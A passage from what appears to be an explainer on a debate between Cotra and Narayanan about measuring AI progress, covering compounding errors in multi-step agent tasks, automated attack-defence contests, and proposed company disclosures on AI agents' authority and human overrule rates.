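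The assistant is a harder test than it sounds because errors accumulate over many steps. If a trip takes 20 steps and the assistant gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes only 82 per cent of trips without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes 98 per cent. A demonstration can succeed at either level, so testers would have to count failures over thousands of trips to tell the two apart. Narayanan said in April 2025 that a dependable assistant of this kind in 2025 or 2026 would be a "big shift" for him, because it would mean that several separate obstacles had been overcome within a year or two.

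He would like to see regular contests between automated attackers and automated defenders, like one that DARPA, the American military research agency, ended in 2016. If attackers won a larger share as both sides got better AI, he would see that as a reason to consider slowing development. Testing AI attacks on an undefended network can't show whether better AI favours attackers, because only one side has the AI.

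The two sides come closest to agreement on AI companies. Cotra asked Narayanan how he would react if outsiders could see these companies giving AI systems broad authority, including over purchases and large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Both want companies to disclose such information. A useful disclosure would list the systems that AI agents can change without a person's approval, the largest sum they can spend, and how often a human overrules them. If the agents' authority grew quickly while people came to overrule them only rarely, one would still have to check whether the agents had become more reliable or people had stopped reviewing their decisions.
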